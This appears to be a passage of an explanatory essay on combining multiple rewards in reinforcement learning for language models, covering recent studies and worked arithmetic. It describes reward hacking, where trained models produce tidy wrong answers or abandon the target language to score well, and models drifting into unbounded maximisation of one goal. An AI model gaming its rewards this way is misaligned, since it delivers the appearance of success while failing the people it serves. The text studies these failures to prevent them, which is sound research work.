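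In one experiment, a small language model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy and the other measured its readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much damage simply adding rewards together can do. "Reward hacking" usually means that a model exploits a flaw in a reward. In this study, each reward measured something the researchers wanted, and they attribute the hacking to the way the rewards were added together.

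Researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, using eight answers per problem. They gave equal weight to rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a length of at most 2,800 tokens. Longer answers of up to 3,000 tokens earned partial credit for length.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to produce short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3.

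Such a habit is hard to unlearn, because a model trained with GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every problem were equally hard, a model with 25.8% accuracy would get all eight answers in a group wrong about 9% of the time. At 9% accuracy, this would happen about 47% of the time.

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose is to change the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. The method turns each of these signals into a number, multiplies the three together, and rescales the results so that the average weight is 1. For the shortfall, the number in this experiment is

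ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all rewards − average of this reward)))

Suppose accuracy averages 0.25, format and length both average 0.95, and the other two signals are the same for all three rewards. The weights become 2.45 for accuracy and 0.27 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length then earns 2.45, and a wrong answer that succeeds on both earns 0.55. Rewards that fall further short get more weight, much as they did in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent.

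The following table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of competition and test problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Trained with fixed, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Trained with changing weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics. Yet it has the best average of the three scores, and the fixed sum rewarded an equal average. Yuan and colleagues describe the model as trapped, since a tidy correct answer would earn more than a tidy wrong one. That may be true, but their remedy didn't produce a better solution to the original problem either. It did better by giving accuracy more weight, as the researchers had wanted.

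A better fixed sum might therefore have helped. The one unequal set of fixed weights tested, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, raised accuracy to 45.92. But under these weights, a wrong answer that gets full credit on the other rewards still earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that gets no credit on them. A much heavier weight on accuracy would have been a fairer test of the fixed sum.

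The training method matters too. PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, reached an accuracy of 54.34 with the same fixed, equal weights, slightly below the untrained model's. So summing the rewards lowered accuracy much more with GRPO than with PPO. The main results come from single training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret.

The same study suggests that adding rewards is harmless when they tend to rise together. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which usually do, an equally weighted sum did nearly as well as one with changing weights (81.01 against 81.55 for one model). But in a task where models had to answer questions and cite sources, rewarding citations could come at the expense of correctness. In one case, the retrieved text named the right person, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, well-cited description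 of a government department and never answered the question.

### Scaling, conditions and several reward functions

Ichihara et al. and Liu et al. both rescale each reward separately before adding them. When the better of two answers earns both points, the signals then become −1.41 and +1.41, twice as strong as when it earns only one. In the Japanese experiment, a separate judge preferred translations from the model trained with the usual method over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With separate scaling, this rose to 68.8%.

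Separate scaling prevents a reward from dominating just because of its units, but it gives the rewards equal influence, which may also be wrong. When Yuan and colleagues tried separate scaling with fixed weights, accuracy was 52.54, much better than 37.53 but still below that of the untrained model.

Changing the weights doesn't always work as expected, either. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often it exceeded the limit, because brevity was much easier to learn than mathematics. Giving the length reward only for correct answers helped. With separate scaling, this change raised accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had 55.4%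 accuracy and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar rule. Wrong answers earn 0 and correct ones earn between 0.9 and 1, depending on their style, so good style can't make up for an error. A single number can give correctness priority here because each answer is either right or wrong. If correctness could vary by tiny amounts, the 0.1 reserved for style would sometimes outweigh a small difference in correctness.

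A different approach is to treat the right reward as uncertain. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a range of possible reward functions, each with a probability. The model writes several answers, and each reward function counts only the answer it scores highest.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for foraging, another gives 1 for drinking, and each is equally likely to apply. An agent makes two choices, and only the better one counts. If it always forages, it satisfies only the first function, so its expected score is 0.5. If it picks each activity half the time, it has a 75% chance of satisfying whichever function applies, so its expected score is 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this even split is optimal. Averaging the two functions into one reward would give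 the agent no reason to vary its choices. Counting only the best choice suits a model that offers a user several drafts, since only one has to be good, but a thirsty animal can't discard the choices that turned out badly.

### A household agent with seven values

Designers can also give an agent a list of values while it is acting, rather than during training. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lives in a simulated home, receives no instructions and has to decide for itself whether to eat, tidy up or read a book.

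Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. The researchers dropped power, tradition and universalism, which they thought had little relevance to one agent at home. They split security into bodily and environmental security, merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", and added "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing everyday things well. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement, for a total of seven values.

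Each action produces a list of seven gains, and fixed weights on those gains describe the agent's personality. An agent that puts security first might steady a wobbling vase before clearing up some rubbish, while one that cares more about stewardship might clear up the rubbish first. A language model proposes goals, a critic checks whether they serve the agent's values, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. Repeating similar actions brings diminishing returns, so the agent gains little from cleaning the same table again.

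The agent managed conflicting values over long periods in ways that agents driven by instructions or by simple needs did not. But one of the main measures was total value gained, which this agent, unlike an instruction-following one, was designed to maximise.

The agent has seven values but still ranks plans by a weighted sum. Listing the values separately makes it easy to see why the agent prefers one plan to another, and to create a new personality by changing the weights. The diminishing returns probably do more than the list does to keep its behaviour varied, because without them the agent could choose the activity with the highest weighted gain every time.

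### Does a trained model have one scale?

Training a model on one number doesn't necessarily make it value everything on one scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a scale in 23 language models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two possible events it preferred, drawing from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

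They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

These utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples showed circular preferences. The value of a gamble was also closer to the average value of its outcomes in larger models, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

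The utilities also implied trade-offs that no developer would have chosen. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life appeared to be worth roughly ten American lives. So a fitted scale can reveal preferences that a model's answers to direct questions might contradict.

The format of the questions may have created some of this order. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", so it couldn't reply that two outcomes were incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident choices as a sign of completeness, but a model that can't compare some outcomes could still learn to answer confidently. Their results on delayed payments also count against a simple reward. GPT-4o discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people often do. If it applied the same curve at every date, its preferences between some payments would reverse as they came closer, which the axiom about time rules out.

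The more serious doubt is whether these utilities motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

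Other models judged the work without being told what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since work done after plain encouragement to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor's promise still had some effect, because when success would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

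The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or their training may have taught them to do equally good work for any acceptable cause. Either way, a scale that predicts a model's survey answers is not necessarily the one that determines its actions, if such a scale exists. Utilities fitted to actions may predict them better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated preferences from models' choices under uncertainty, and these estimates described the models' actions much more accurately than their stated preferences did.

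Language models are also inconsistent when they estimate how much someone else values things. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, the second item plus $10 should be worth as much to them as the first. The models' answers broke rules like this so often that no single utility function could summarise them accurately. This matters for any system that uses a language model to decide what its user wants.

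Choices between pairs also don't show whether a model can keep several things in balance over time. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025). In simple text simulations, a language model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, or divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to maximise one quantity without limit and neglect the rest, and they rarely recovered. Pihlakas and colleagues think the models have an underlying bias towards pursuing a single unbounded goal.

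However, a model that tends to copy its own recent actions would drift in much the same way, because a long simulation fills its input with examples of those actions. The tests also date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But the tests measure the right thing, because an agent that handles thirst correctly for fifty steps and then stops doing so is not safe to leave unsupervised.

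### Is a list of rewards safer?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single scalar reward makes unsafe extremes more likely, because a capable agent will sacrifice anything the reward doesn't protect. With a vector reward, designers can put safety first, limit each kind of benefit and change the balance later. The mathematics models that wrote neat but wrong answers are a small example of this danger.

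Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps improving its incomplete reward will eventually make the person worse off without limit.

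For example, suppose an agent divides ten hours between food, water and shelter for its owner. The owner's utility is the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts, but the agent's reward leaves out shelter.

| Hours on food | Hours on water | Hours on shelter | Agent's reward | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.61 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 4.95 | 4.95 | 0.1 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
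| 4.9995 | 4.9995 | 0.001 | 3.22 | −3.69 |

Each step down the table raises the agent's reward by less than the step before and lowers the owner's utility by more. As the time spent on shelter approaches zero, the owner's utility falls without limit.

This result comes from leaving shelter out of the reward, so it does not favour vectors as such. An agent that received food and water as separate rewards would still take every hour from shelter if it always preferred more of both. Diminishing returns don't prevent this either, since the reward in the table already has them. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that combines scores for length, variety of words and punctuation with a penalty for very short answers. None of these four parts measures whether the explanation is correct or safe, so the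 model has to rely on its earlier training for that.

Limits are more useful against omissions. If the agent wants only three hours each of food and water, it has no reason to take the other four hours away from shelter. A scalar can include the same limit, though, by counting no more than three hours of each:

reward = min(food, 3) + min(water, 3)

The protection comes from the limit rather than from the number of rewards. It is incomplete, because an agent that can't be sure it has reached its target might keep collecting to become more certain.

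A single number can also give one goal priority over another, for example by rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct. The theorem that only weighted sums of rewards can be expressed as a scalar Markov reward is less of an obstacle here than it is for an animal. A language model often receives its reward at the end of a complete answer, when the scorer can see everything the model wrote, so the reward can combine the scores in any way the developer likes. One number per answer still can't express a rule about averages, such as being as helpful as possible while keeping unsafe answers below 1% overall.

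Using a reward vector also leaves open who decides how to combine its parts. Reflection AI ranks its principles, putting safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, accuracy and following instructions next, and helpfulness last. That ranking is a judgement about what matters, and a developer who ranked the principles differently could train a very different model from the same scores.

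The best argument for keeping rewards separate is that people may need to adjust them later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person revise the reward as the agent works, which may be necessary because priorities can change, as the raters' did when they moved from coverage to focus. Developers can replace a scalar reward too, but an agent that has stored only totals must then relearn them, like the hungry animal that becomes thirsty.

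Each score is worth recording separately, even when training adds them up. During the five steps in which the mathematics model lost most of its accuracy, its total reward rose by more than a third. Anyone who watched only the total would have thought training was going well.
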